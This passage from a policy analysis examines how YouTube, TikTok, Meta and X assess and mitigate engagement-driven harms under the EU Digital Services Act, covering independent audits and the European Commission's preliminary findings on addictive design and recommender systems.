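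YouTube gives no figures on how many young people see the reminders, how many follow them, or whether those who follow them sleep more. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the report with internal documents from US lawsuits. In those documents, YouTube staff discussing goals for 2025 wrote, "We don't know if our break and bedtime reminders 'work'", and added that they hadn't looked too deeply.

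YouTube has previously measured how long and how late young people watch. According to documents for a 2019 strategy meeting, US teenagers watched an average of 88 minutes a day, and 7% of teenagers watched after midnight on school nights. In a survey of young users, 13%, or about 36 million people, regretted how long they had stayed on YouTube in the past week, and 30% reported that YouTube had cut into their sleep. The company also knew that autoplay had raised total watch time by 4% when it became the default in 2015. According to the plaintiffs, autoplay's share of watch time roughly doubled at night.

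A trial of the bedtime reminder would be comparatively small. If 7% of teenagers watch after midnight and the reminder reduced this to 6%, YouTube could detect the difference with about 9,500 teenagers in each of two groups, by the statistical standards used earlier. The reminder might work, but that isn't a safe assumption, because TikTok's screen-time prompt barely reduced use.

Most of the internal documents became public through plaintiffs' filings, and many predate YouTube's current tools or describe American users, so they are weak evidence about European teenagers in 2025. But they do show that the company could have collected the data missing from its report.

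The main performance figure YouTube publishes is its violative view rate, the estimated percentage of all views that go to videos breaking its rules. This is a better measure of moderation than a count of removals because it reflects what people watch. But it can be misleading about compulsive viewing. If 10 of every 10,000 views go to forbidden videos, the rate is 0.10%. If users then compulsively watch another 1,000 permitted videos, the rate falls to 0.09%, and YouTube appears slightly safer.

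The year-to-year changes that Bernard lists for YouTube are again mostly about content. "Misinformation" became "misleading information", and "authoritative sources" became "high-quality sources".

### TikTok and "Concentrated Content"

In its 2023 report, TikTok presented screen-time tools as a way to protect minors but did not directly acknowledge that its design might contribute to the overuse those tools address. In the foreword to its 2024 report, it presented expanded screen-time interventions as one of two main initiatives for responsible digital habits. By 2025 TikTok was discussing the feed itself as a risk that spans its other risk categories, which is the closest any of the three companies comes to identifying its ranking as a cause of harm.

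Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines how the 2025 report treats what TikTok calls "Concentrated Content", meaning repeated exposure to similar videos. TikTok makes three important concessions:

- Recommendations based on a user's interests and past engagement may narrow what the user sees.
- Watching such videos repeatedly may harm well-being even if every one of them follows the rules.
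- Recommender systems may contribute to extended use.

For adults, though, TikTok attributes the risk to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", which shifts attention away from the feed.

TikTok rates this risk only as part of a category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates the category's severity as Medium-High and its probability as Likely, which gives an inherent risk of Medium-High. After safeguards, the residual risk is Medium. Because these risks share one rating, better enforcement against dangerous challenges could lower it even if runs of sad videos continued as before.

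The main safeguard against Concentrated Content is dispersion, in which software avoids recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. TikTok applies it to videos it permits, since it can remove the others. TikTok doesn't specify how many similar videos it tolerates in a row, writing only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

TikTok cites removals as evidence for the lower rating. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, it removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges, all after user reports. Isola points out that one cannot tell from removal figures whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

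Suppose TikTok hosts 10,000 videos about sadness, of which 200 break its rules, and it removes all 200. In a week, the user from our opening example sees 50 of the remaining videos if dispersion works and 250 if it fails. TikTok reports 200 removals either way. The figure might even look better if dispersion fails, because people who see more of these videos have more chances to report those that break the rules.

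Any removal count, however accurate, includes only videos that break a rule. It therefore misses proxy failures in which every video is permitted and the harm comes from the sequence, as in much of Chase Nasca's feed.

TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025. That is less than 6% of its EU users, who number more than 45 million. Chapman and Steinberg object that nobody can tell from this figure whether the tool is succeeding. People may have used it to block anything from videos about self-harm to spoilers for a television series.

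A useful figure would be the share of teenagers who receive, say, ten or more videos on one of these themes within an hour, with and without dispersion. TikTok could have measured that share with its 2022 control group in the United States. A second measurement could compare how the two groups feel a few weeks later.

TikTok had also tested its screen-time tools. Chapman and Steinberg report that, according to internal documents from US lawsuits, managers would accept a fall of up to 5% in time spent by groups such as minors and excessive users. For teenagers at the 90th percentile, who used TikTok for about 242 minutes a day, that allowed a cut of about 12 minutes. An expert witness for the plaintiffs reports that the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. The EU report presents the tools as a safeguard but gives few details of their effect.

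### The newest round

Scott and Jahangir find four recurring topics in the 2026 reports of twelve services: the guidelines on minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. Google added risks such as unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its report. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but did not make clear whether this was all the AI-generated content on the platform.

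Ranking objectives are not among the four topics. The reports may still discuss them, because the comparison relies on exact word searches, which miss passages that use other terms. Scott and Jahangir write that the documents fail to address whether companies are keeping users safe online. More detailed reviews of this round will take time, as ECNL's review of the first three years of assessments appeared in March 2026.

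### What the reviewers looked for

Several organisations have examined the earlier reports using different methods, and they largely agree.

The Coordination Group, a network of civil society organisations, reviewed the first round of risk assessments from Google, Meta, TikTok and X for useful practices and gaps. In one of its examples, X acknowledged that heavy use may increase the risk of depression and anxiety, but the safeguard it cited was a ban on promoting suicide or self-harm, which does little to reduce heavy use. The Knight-Georgetown Institute welcomed the assessments as a step towards transparency, but found that they gave no new information on platform risks or on whether the safeguards worked.

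Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy compared how the first two published rounds of risk assessments covered civic discourse and elections. They scored each company from "very weak" to "very strong" on four questions: whether it analyses its own design as a source of risk, how broadly it understands civic discourse, whether outsiders can assess its safeguards, and how open it is about its teams and consultations. Meta scored "very weak" on whether outsiders can assess its safeguards and "weak" on the other three. Google scored "weak" on design and safeguards and "limited", the middle score, on the other two. The two organisations conclude that the second round shows no substantive progress.

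ECNL reviewed three years of risk assessments from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, focusing on fundamental rights. It found that the later reports were easier to read but hardly better in content. The platforms shared no information about algorithms other than those used for automated moderation. They also did not respond to outside research, including Amnesty's work on TikTok, although under a DSA recital they should use the best available scientific insights.

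ECNL also shows that a company's risk assessment can omit figures the company publishes elsewhere. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 moderation decisions that users complained about, or 51%, and TikTok reversed about 43%. TikTok reports that its automated moderation is over 98% accurate. A high reversal rate may be compatible with high accuracy, since people mostly contest decisions they think are wrong, but neither company discussed this in its assessment.

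The reviewers' agreement is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because ECNL belongs to the Coordination Group, the reviewers build on one another's work, and all of them want more disclosure. Judgements such as "weak" also depend on the reader. But the reviewers' most important criticisms concern matters of fact, such as whether a report contains a figure for the effect of bedtime reminders.

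### The Board's report

Article 35 requires the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, to publish a yearly overview of the main risks and good ways to reduce them. The first appeared in November 2025. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes it as mostly a recap of what companies and outside groups had already stated. The overview records concerns that recommender systems could promote harmful or illegal content to increase engagement.

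The Board's report catalogues the platforms' measures without assessing how well they work. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* nevertheless presents it as finding that the measures are proving effective. The Board also expressly declined to evaluate whether platforms comply, as Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy point out. The two groups worry that platforms will take this restraint as a sign that small procedural improvements are enough.

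The European Board for Digital Services' second report, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), pays particular attention to minors and how the risk rules can protect them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the Board needs to examine platforms' risk assessments critically and make more use of research by academics and civil society.

### The platforms' case

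Companies can fairly complain that there are no agreed metrics. Google writes that it developed its method "absent regulatory guidance", by combining the law's requirements with methods from fields such as human rights and business risk. The Knight-Georgetown Institute accepts that platforms are not well placed to establish comparable measures on their own. If one company published its rate of regretted viewing and its competitors published nothing, it could look worse than them simply because it had released a figure.

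The lack of standard metrics is a better explanation for why reports are hard to compare than for why they contain so little evidence. YouTube developed its violative view rate without an EU standard and has published it since 2021. Any company can compare users who get a safeguard with users who don't, whatever its competitors measure. Standard metrics would also have a drawback, because companies would start to optimise for them.

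The other argument is commercial secrecy. Google marks each page of its report "confidential and commercially sensitive", and X redacts many of its moderation figures. Secrecy about ranking weights has some justification, since publishers and political parties adapted their posts to Facebook's ranking once they worked out what it rewarded. But a platform could publish how much a reminder reduces late-night viewing without revealing any weights. Snap's EU assessment already includes the average time minors spend on particular features.

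Publishing such results may also carry a legal risk. Chapman and Steinberg observe that internal research and risk metrics are increasingly the basis for liability in the United States. If a company reports that its bedtime reminders don't work, plaintiffs can use the report against it. A company can avoid that risk by never testing the reminders, but it would lose this advantage if every platform had to run the same test.

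## What the independent auditors examined and concluded

The published risk assessments leave out most of the evidence a reader would need to check them. Independent auditors can ask for that evidence, such as YouTube's research on its bedtime reminders or TikTok's tests of its feed, and could report publicly whether the safeguards work. So far, they have mostly checked whether platforms follow documented procedures, and for several of the largest social networks they have given no opinion on the duties that matter most for ranking.

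### Who audits whom

Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that three of the Big Four accounting firms (EY, KPMG and Deloitte) carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, published in late 2024. Among social media platforms, according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting, which is not a Big Four firm.

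Of these 19 services, only AliExpress and X changed auditors for the second round. Google kept EY. A firm that stays on doesn't have to learn a complicated service afresh every year, but one that may keep a client for up to ten years also has a reason not to upset it. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but detailed accounting rules settle most of what a company must report, so an auditor who gives in to a client has to depart from a written standard. The DSA's risk duties come with few such standards.

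### How an auditor tests one duty

In EY's first audit of YouTube, published as Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), Google's managers declared which duties YouTube had met between 28 August 2023 and 31 May 2024. EY then tested the declaration one paragraph of the law at a time, using the legal text as its criterion, supplemented by Google's own definitions of vague terms. After interviewing managers, it tested Google's internal controls (procedures meant to ensure compliance), checked the outcomes directly, or did both. It treated a failure as material if a control worked for less than 95% of the period, or if more than 5% of cases contained an error.

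The audit of Google's data access for researchers shows how much an auditor's conclusion can depend on the platform's own definitions. The DSA requires platforms to give access "without undue delay". Google told EY that it usually does so within 15 to 30 days, unless special circumstances require a closer review. EY checked a sample of requests, found that Google had met its own deadline, and gave a positive opinion. According to Holznagel, Facebook's audit also shows that the company defines "frequently" posting illegal content as seven infringements in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. He found no case where EY told Facebook that one of its definitions was inadequate.

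EY usually examines 25 cases when there are more than 250 and it has other evidence. When it relies on a single control or only on direct checks, it may examine 60. These sample sizes fit the 5% threshold reasonably well. If 5% of all cases are faulty, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty case, and a sample of 25 has about a 72% chance. If EY finds one error that looks random, it tests at least 15 more cases.

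This is a sensible way to check whether a platform answers complaints on time, since each answer is either late or not. But a ranked feed can harm people without producing any errors to count. A sample of rankings from the feed in the loneliness example would contain no exceptions, whether it included 60 rankings or 60,000.

### What EY checked at YouTube

EY read documentation and code for a YouTube recommender system and found that the main parameters matched the ones Google publishes. It confirmed that the system uses the preferences a user selects. It also inspected dashboards and concluded that, by preset thresholds, the model's performance had not changed significantly.

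None of these checks could reveal a poor ranking objective. In the earlier example, giving the survey answer a weight of 2 put a cooking video at the top of the feed, while a weight of 0.1 left the loneliness video there. Both versions would match the same published list because they use the same four parameters. EY describes the performance check without giving its measures or thresholds. If performance means accuracy in predicting what people will watch, a feed can perform very well even if it keeps teenagers up until two in the morning.

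EY wrote that it had examined only certain aspects of some of YouTube's algorithms and gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may reproduce the biases of the people who program them. Holznagel calls this a white flag and replies that such suspicions are a reason to investigate. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. Part of this may be standard legal caution, since EY evidently did read some code. Even so, a positive opinion on YouTube's risk assessment is not an outside judgement on what its feed maximises.

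EY inspected the criteria, thresholds and reasons behind the severity and probability scores in Google's risk assessment, and found the assessment appropriate. It also had to establish whether Google had tested its assumptions with the groups most affected by each risk. It relied on workshops with Google's in-house experts and stakeholders, and on invitations, attendance records and blog posts from events with outside organisations. These records show that meetings took place, but not whether anyone there asked teenagers if they regretted the time they spent on YouTube, or whether Google changed a score because of the answers.

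EY's opinion on this duty was "positive with comments". In its comments, EY recommended that Google document its reasoning well enough for an auditor to reproduce a risk rating from the evidence. Outside reviewers had complained that they could not check the platforms' ratings, and EY seems to have had some of the same difficulty despite its full access. EY also asked for more detail on how much each factor in Article 34(2), including the design of recommender systems, influences each risk. This is the closest EY comes in the audit to asking whether ranking causes harm, but Google could meet the request by improving its written explanation, without taking new measurements.

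EY's opinion on reducing risks, under Article 35, was simply "positive". By the end of the audit period, nine months after the first risk assessment, Google had not finished validating any of the new measures it had planned in response. EY therefore declared two of its three criteria inapplicable, including whether measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". It based its opinion on Google's plans and procedures, and on whether Google had considered each kind of measure the law lists. Google also treats older safeguards, such as bedtime reminders, as reducing the residual risk, but EY's account of Article 35 describes no test of whether they work.

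### Duties that auditors skipped

EY reached an opinion on YouTube's risk duties, but Albert found that the auditors of four other services issued disclaimers of opinion on those duties because the Commission was already investigating. The table gives the first-round results for four social networks.

| Platform | Auditor | Assessing risks (Article 34) | Reducing risks (Article 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
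| Facebook | EY | Disclaimer | Disclaimer |
| TikTok | KPMG | Disclaimer | Disclaimer |
| YouTube | EY | Positive with comments | Positive |
| X | FTI Consulting | Negative on the influence of design and other factors | Negative |

Instagram and AliExpress also received disclaimers. (The platforms' duty to keep supporting documents, in Article 34(3), is easier to audit and drew mostly positive opinions.)

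The gaps went well beyond the risk assessments. According to Holznagel's list, EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including the ban on manipulative design and the protection of minors. KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, also including the protection of minors. The Commission tends to investigate where it suspects a breach, so the auditors gave no opinion on the duties where an independent check would have been most useful.

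EY argued that it lacked a sufficient basis for an opinion because the Commission might hold significant evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel answers that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. He adds that Facebook had cooperated fully, by EY's own account, and that platforms can remove sensitive passages from the public version of a report. His case is strong, because someone else may always hold evidence that an auditor lacks, and auditors ordinarily deal with this by stating what they examined.

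Disclaimers can also make a company look more compliant than it is. MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles* reports that Meta fully complied with more than 90% of the duties evaluated in its first audit and needed adjustments in five areas, which fits 49 out of 54. If the 54 exclude the 14 duties on which EY gave no opinion, the audit confirmed full compliance with 49 of 68 duties, or 72%.

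### X replaces its auditor

FTI Consulting's audit of X showed that an auditor could give an opinion during an investigation. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023 over several suspected breaches, including of its risk duties. FTI still audited those duties and found that X had failed to comply with Articles 34(2) and 35(1). No other auditor in that round gave a negative opinion on the risk duties.

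FTI's objections concerned ranking more directly than anything in EY's report on YouTube. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. FTI also criticised X's treatment of its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to also consider the risks that leaving such posts online might create.

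X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, the uncertain meaning of the law, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO for the second round. BDO followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include BDO, EY, KPMG and Deloitte. The guidance advises auditors in many cases to withhold conclusions on duties under investigation.

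X was entitled to change auditors, and some EU audit rules require rotation to protect independence. Its motive is impossible to prove. But the change replaced negative opinions with none, and Albert reasonably asks whether a platform can now exchange an inconvenient auditor for a more deferential one. If platforms can do that without consequence, other auditors may be more reluctant to issue negative opinions.

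FTI's audit was stricter than the others but broadly similar in kind. FTI faulted X for missing analysis and documents but did not measure how X's feed affected its users. A platform could satisfy such an auditor with a thorough written assessment, without changing its ranking weights. Holznagel also acknowledges that X may have received more criticism partly because it complied less.

### Fewer negative opinions in the second round

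KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the opinions in 23 reports published in late 2025. Positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, positive opinions with comments fell from 17% to 15%, and negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG has an interest in a favourable picture because it carries out some of these audits and offers advice on DSA compliance, but anyone can check its figures against the published reports.

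Those percentages include only the duties on which an auditor reached a conclusion. In a hypothetical case, a platform has 50 duties, and its auditor gives 40 positive opinions, 5 positive opinions with comments and 5 negative ones. If the auditor withholds its opinion on the last five the next year, the share of positive opinions rises from 80% to 89% and the negative opinions disappear, although the service has not changed. Something like this happened at X, where KPMG found no negative opinions on individual duties in the second round. BDO's overall opinion on X was still negative because of the number of investigations. KPMG's second count also covers four platforms that were new to the audits.

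The results for the duties closest to ranking varied a good deal:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider design and other factors, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Explain the main ranking parameters, Article 27(1) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
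| Offer a feed without profiling, Article 38 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

Auditors were thus most satisfied with the duties that a platform can meet by publishing a text or adding a setting. A year earlier, 22% of the opinions on Article 38 had been negative, so platforms probably fixed some real faults. KPMG notes that many platforms still say too little about how they weight their parameters. It also reports that auditors' main requests on Articles 34 and 35 were for better documentation, especially for new features, and clearer links between safeguards and measurable controls.

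The overall opinions are less informative, because one failed duty is normally enough to make the whole result negative. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, including YouTube and TikTok. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion, again because of the Commission's investigations. The live-streaming pornography site Stripchat had a fully positive result, while Wikipedia, which has no advertising and no feed ranked by engagement, had the highest share of negative opinions. KPMG's method may exaggerate Wikipedia's failures, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the Act and KPMG applied it to every duty within that article. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to read these results as a measure of how well a service treats its users.

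In one opinion, an auditor did find that a design that keeps people on a service broke the ban on manipulative design. The platform, which KPMG does not name, used infinite scroll and time-limited promotional offers. The offers suggest that it is more likely an online shop than a social network. Still, the opinion shows that an auditor can find a breach in a feature that works as its designers intended, if a legal duty covers the design itself and the auditor is willing to interpret that duty.

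The third round of audits began to appear in late November 2026. FTI again stands out for its strictness, which was not limited to X. It now audits Pornhub, which had refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe services and threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected this argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running.

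### A feed option that did not last

Article 38 requires Facebook to offer a feed without profiling. Facebook's version is a good test of the audits because the duty is simple and a court has since ruled on it. Holznagel calls the choice of this feed "non-sticky" because the app went back to the profiled feed, as digital rights groups had pointed out. Users who wanted to avoid profiling had to notice each time Facebook switched back and choose the feed without profiling again.

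EY raised no objection. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) quotes EY's finding on the related duty in Article 27(3), that users could select and change their preferred option "at any time" and could reach it easily. This was true, but to find the problem, an auditor would have had to choose the option, close the app and reopen it, which takes about a minute.

In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in *Bits of Freedom v Meta*, a case brought by a Dutch digital rights group. The court held that a choice that does not persist undermines the control over information that the DSA is supposed to give users, and is a prohibited manipulative design. It ordered Meta to make Facebook and Instagram remember the choice for users in the Netherlands. Meta said it would appeal. The ruling came in summary proceedings, a fast procedure that leads to provisional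 orders, so it does not settle the law for the whole EU.

EY had checked whether the option existed. The judges asked what it was for, and concluded that it should give people a real choice. They used no technical expertise or data that EY lacked. According to KPMG's count, no auditor gave a negative opinion on Article 38 in the second round either, although those reports came out some weeks after the judgment. The auditors had probably finished their work before the judgment, but Facebook's option had already been visibly resetting.

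Auditors seem to notice when an option is missing. MSPoweruser reports that Meta's adjustments after its first audit included giving Facebook Dating users a way to avoid recommendations based on their activity. An option that exists but achieves little is harder to catch with this method.

In March 2026, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, brought a complaint against YouTube much like the one against Meta. EY had given YouTube a positive opinion on Article 38 in its first audit, after testing this duty more thoroughly than most. It inspected the code, switched profiling off and compared the recommendations before and after. But to switch profiling off, a viewer had to turn off or delete her watch and search history through her Google account, and so lose the record of what she had watched. EY's stated criterion was that at least one option without profiling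 should exist. It did not include how easily a viewer could find the option or what she had to give up to use it.

### Different tests for the same duty

Solarova and colleagues compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on four duties that involve algorithms. They found that auditors had tested the same duty in quite different ways. For the duty to let users change how a feed ranks content, EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a change of settings, but for Facebook and Instagram it confirmed only that the settings were available. The Facebook and Instagram reports are nearly identical, although the two services have different users and content.

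At TikTok, KPMG tried to establish whether the settings had altered the feed appropriately throughout the audit period. It could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made, so it gave a negative opinion. TikTok received a worse result than Facebook partly because its auditor tried to answer a harder question. Solarova and colleagues observe that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence tended to reach negative conclusions, while auditors accepted other claims with little evidence behind them. Four reports are too few to establish a general pattern, but these results give platforms an incentive to choose less demanding auditors.

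The same paper recommends that auditors run their own test accounts. Checking documents is not enough, because a platform's explanations can be wrong. In research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who compared that explanation with TikTok's documentation might well have found that they matched.

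Auditors could do more with this method than outside researchers can. They could record the ranking scores along with the recommendations and find out which predicted action had pushed a tenth video about sadness to the top. Test accounts have no well-being, so this would not show whether the feed harms anyone. To find that out, auditors would have to ask for the platform's surveys and long-running experiments, which Article 37 already allows them to request. Solarova and colleagues develop such methods, so they are inclined to favour them. They also read only the public versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done more testing than they disclosed.

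### The auditors' defence

The auditors have reason to complain about the law, because nobody has defined how much regretted viewing or lost sleep is acceptable under Articles 34 and 35. KPMG attributes the many comments on these duties to their "broad and subjective interpretation" and sees a need for more guidance. EY says its professional standards prohibit it from developing its own criteria. When a company's definition is too weak to use, EY can find that the company failed the duty or decline to reach a conclusion, but it cannot substitute a better definition.

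That rule makes sense in ordinary assurance work, where a client and its auditor need fixed criteria, but it fits the DSA badly because the audited company ends up writing much of the criteria itself. In its contract with Meta, EY agreed not to provide opinions of legal interpretation. Holznagel argues that the law itself is the criterion, and that nobody can assess compliance with a law without interpreting it. He accepts that auditors would then sometimes disagree, and regards this as useful while the meaning of the duties is still unsettled. FTI has shown that auditors can interpret the law, for example by applying published readability tests to decide whether X's terms were in plain language.

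Auditors also worry about liability. If EY declared Facebook's risk assessment adequate and the Commission later fined Meta over it, EY might face claims or professional sanctions. Albert sees this as the unstated reason for the disclaimers. The worry is understandable, but it doesn't justify leaving the pages blank, because an auditor could withhold its verdict and still publish what it tested and found, such as how often test accounts received long runs of similar videos. Readers and regulators could use those results whatever the Commission decided.

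The auditors' best argument on algorithms is that the Delegated Regulation on audits requires tests of algorithmic systems only where the auditor still has "reasonable doubts" after its other checks. An auditor satisfied by the documents need not run any. Holznagel replies that this is a minimum, so auditors may always test more. He also notes that, under the same regulation, outside evidence such as regulators' reports should raise doubts, and in his view the opening of an investigation should too. Given what Facebook's own staff wrote about its ranking, it is hard to see how an auditor could have had no doubts.

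On Holznagel's reading, a Commission investigation obliges an auditor to test the algorithm, but under the European Contact Group's guidance, the same investigation is a reason to give no opinion. The Commission could settle this by stating which is right, but it had not formally addressed the question when Albert wrote, after the second round of audits.

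## What the European Commission's investigations found and asked for

Unlike an auditor, the European Commission can order a company to change its service, and it does not depend on the platform for its fee. It has investigated several platforms whose auditors gave no opinion on the risk duties, including Facebook and TikTok. By early December 2026, it had challenged in four cases how these companies hold users' attention. Only the oldest case had a binding outcome.

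| Case | Main changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, 2024 | End a programme that rewarded people for watching | Binding commitments |
| TikTok's addictive design, February 2026 | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender system | Preliminary findings |
| Instagram and Facebook, July 2026 | Disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender system "less engagement-oriented" | Preliminary findings |
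| TikTok's For You feed, November 2026 | Stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users say they want | Preliminary findings |

The Commission can oblige a company to make changes through a final decision or by making the company's offered commitments binding, but not through preliminary findings.

### TikTok Lite's rewards

In April 2024 TikTok launched a smaller version of its app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Adults could earn points by watching and liking videos, following accounts and inviting friends, and exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April because it suspected TikTok had launched the rewards programme without first assessing its risks, especially the risk of addiction. It also threatened to order a suspension.

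TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. It pointed out that minors could not collect them and that it capped the amount of viewing that could earn points each day. TikTok committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. The Commission made these commitments binding on 5 August, 15 weeks after the case began. The case ended without a fine or a finding of breach.

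The rewards would also have made viewing time a worse proxy for user benefit, because someone who plays twenty videos to earn a voucher leaves much the same viewing record as someone who enjoys them. The commitments removed that problem but did not change how TikTok's ranking uses viewing records. They also required fairly little of TikTok, which gave up a new programme in two countries and kept its main feed as it was.

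### TikTok's addictive design

The Commission had opened broader proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, they cover both addictive design and the rabbit-hole effect, in which increasingly similar recommendations can harm users through repetition. The Commission published its first findings on design two years later, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026).

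Investigators used TikTok's risk assessments, its internal data and documents, its answers to information requests, published research, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. They concluded that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommender system could harm users. In their view, TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

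TikTok already collects both figures as engagement data. A ranking system that maximises viewing counts a session at two in the morning as a success, while the Commission treats it as a possible sign of a problem. A company could therefore use data it already has to look for cases like this, where engagement is a poor proxy for user benefit.

TikTok is by far the platform that 13- to 18-year-olds use most after midnight, according to an EU spokesperson cited in Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), by Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt. That is alarming, but it doesn't show how much of this use TikTok's design causes, because some of these teenagers would be awake using another app if the design changed. Measuring the design's effect would require comparing different designs.

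The Commission also found TikTok's safeguards ineffective, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to use the parental controls. In TikTok's own test in the United States, a screen-time prompt reduced average use by 1.4%, which supports the criticism of the screen-time tools.

The Commission wants TikTok to change the "basic design" of the service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective breaks, including at night. It also wants TikTok to adapt the recommender system, but the Commission's public notice does not specify what the system should optimise for instead. TikTok could comply with most of these suggestions without changing its ranking weights.

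*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. The article also reports that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. If the Commission calculated a fine from that figure, the maximum of 6% would be about $11 billion.

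In July 2026 the European Commission issued separate preliminary findings on minors' accounts. They would bar TikTok from recommending videos posted by minors to other users through the For You feed. This would restrict which videos the feed can show, but not how it ranks the rest.

### Instagram and Facebook

The European Commission's findings against Meta on 10 July 2026 closely resemble its February findings against TikTok, and investigators relied on the same kinds of evidence. The Commission objects that Meta failed to consider design features such as autoplay, disregarded information about minors' use at night, and ignored how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. The last objection comes close to addressing the ranking objective, because it concerns what Meta optimises these formats for.

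In the Commission's view, teenagers can easily dismiss Instagram's and Facebook's time-management tools, even those that are on by default, and the tools do not meaningfully reduce use. Tips and links on a separate "safety centre" page also seem insufficient.

The Commission asks Meta to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". This request is more definite than the one it made to TikTok in February, but it still leaves much unspecified. If Meta halved the weight of every kind of engagement, each item's score would halve and the order of the feed would stay the same. To make the ranking less engagement-oriented, Meta would have to add other factors to the score or change the weights relative to one another.

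The size of the change matters too. In the earlier invented example, the loneliness video scored 1.00 and the cooking video 0.90, but the user was more likely to say the next day that the cooking video was worth her time (50% against 20%). Adding those survey predictions to the scores puts the cooking video first only if their weight is above one third. With a lower weight, Meta could truthfully say that its system had become less engagement-oriented, but this user would still see the loneliness video first.

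The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in May 2024, partly over rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram. It was still investigating that issue in July 2026, so it may yet make a more specific demand about ranking.

### TikTok's For You feed

The findings of 6 November 2026 directly address the use of engagement as a proxy for user benefit. Martin reports that officials told journalists EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender system, and that they knew of no earlier enforcement action of this kind anywhere. They said the case differed from the February one, which concerned features such as notifications and endless scrolling.

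Investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. They also examined some 20,000 videos, and brought in psychiatrists, psychologists and system-design specialists to help. They chose videos that were legal and broke none of TikTok's rules, a category one official called the "least harmful". Officials gave the trends "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" as examples. Watching hundreds of such videos in a row can damage the well-being of young or vulnerable viewers, even though a single one may be harmless.

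The Commission chose videos that TikTok's own rules permit, which kept the case from becoming a dispute about moderation. TikTok therefore cannot answer these findings by removing more videos. The cause has to be the order and frequency in which the feed shows these videos.

One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is plausible, since an investigator can count how many similar videos appear in a row, press a button and count again without knowing the ranking weights. The internal documents can then show what the company knew. Access to the algorithm would still be useful for checking a remedy, because a company might remove viewing time from one part of its system and keep it in another.

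Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong the evidence is. Chase Nasca's account received about 540 videos a day, so 20,000 videos would amount to about 37 days of a feed like his. That is enough to show that rabbit holes occur, but whether it shows how common they are depends on how investigators chose the accounts and videos. Officials keep their specific testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which is reasonable but also prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests. TikTok can examine the documents in the Commission's file.

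#### The alleged breaches

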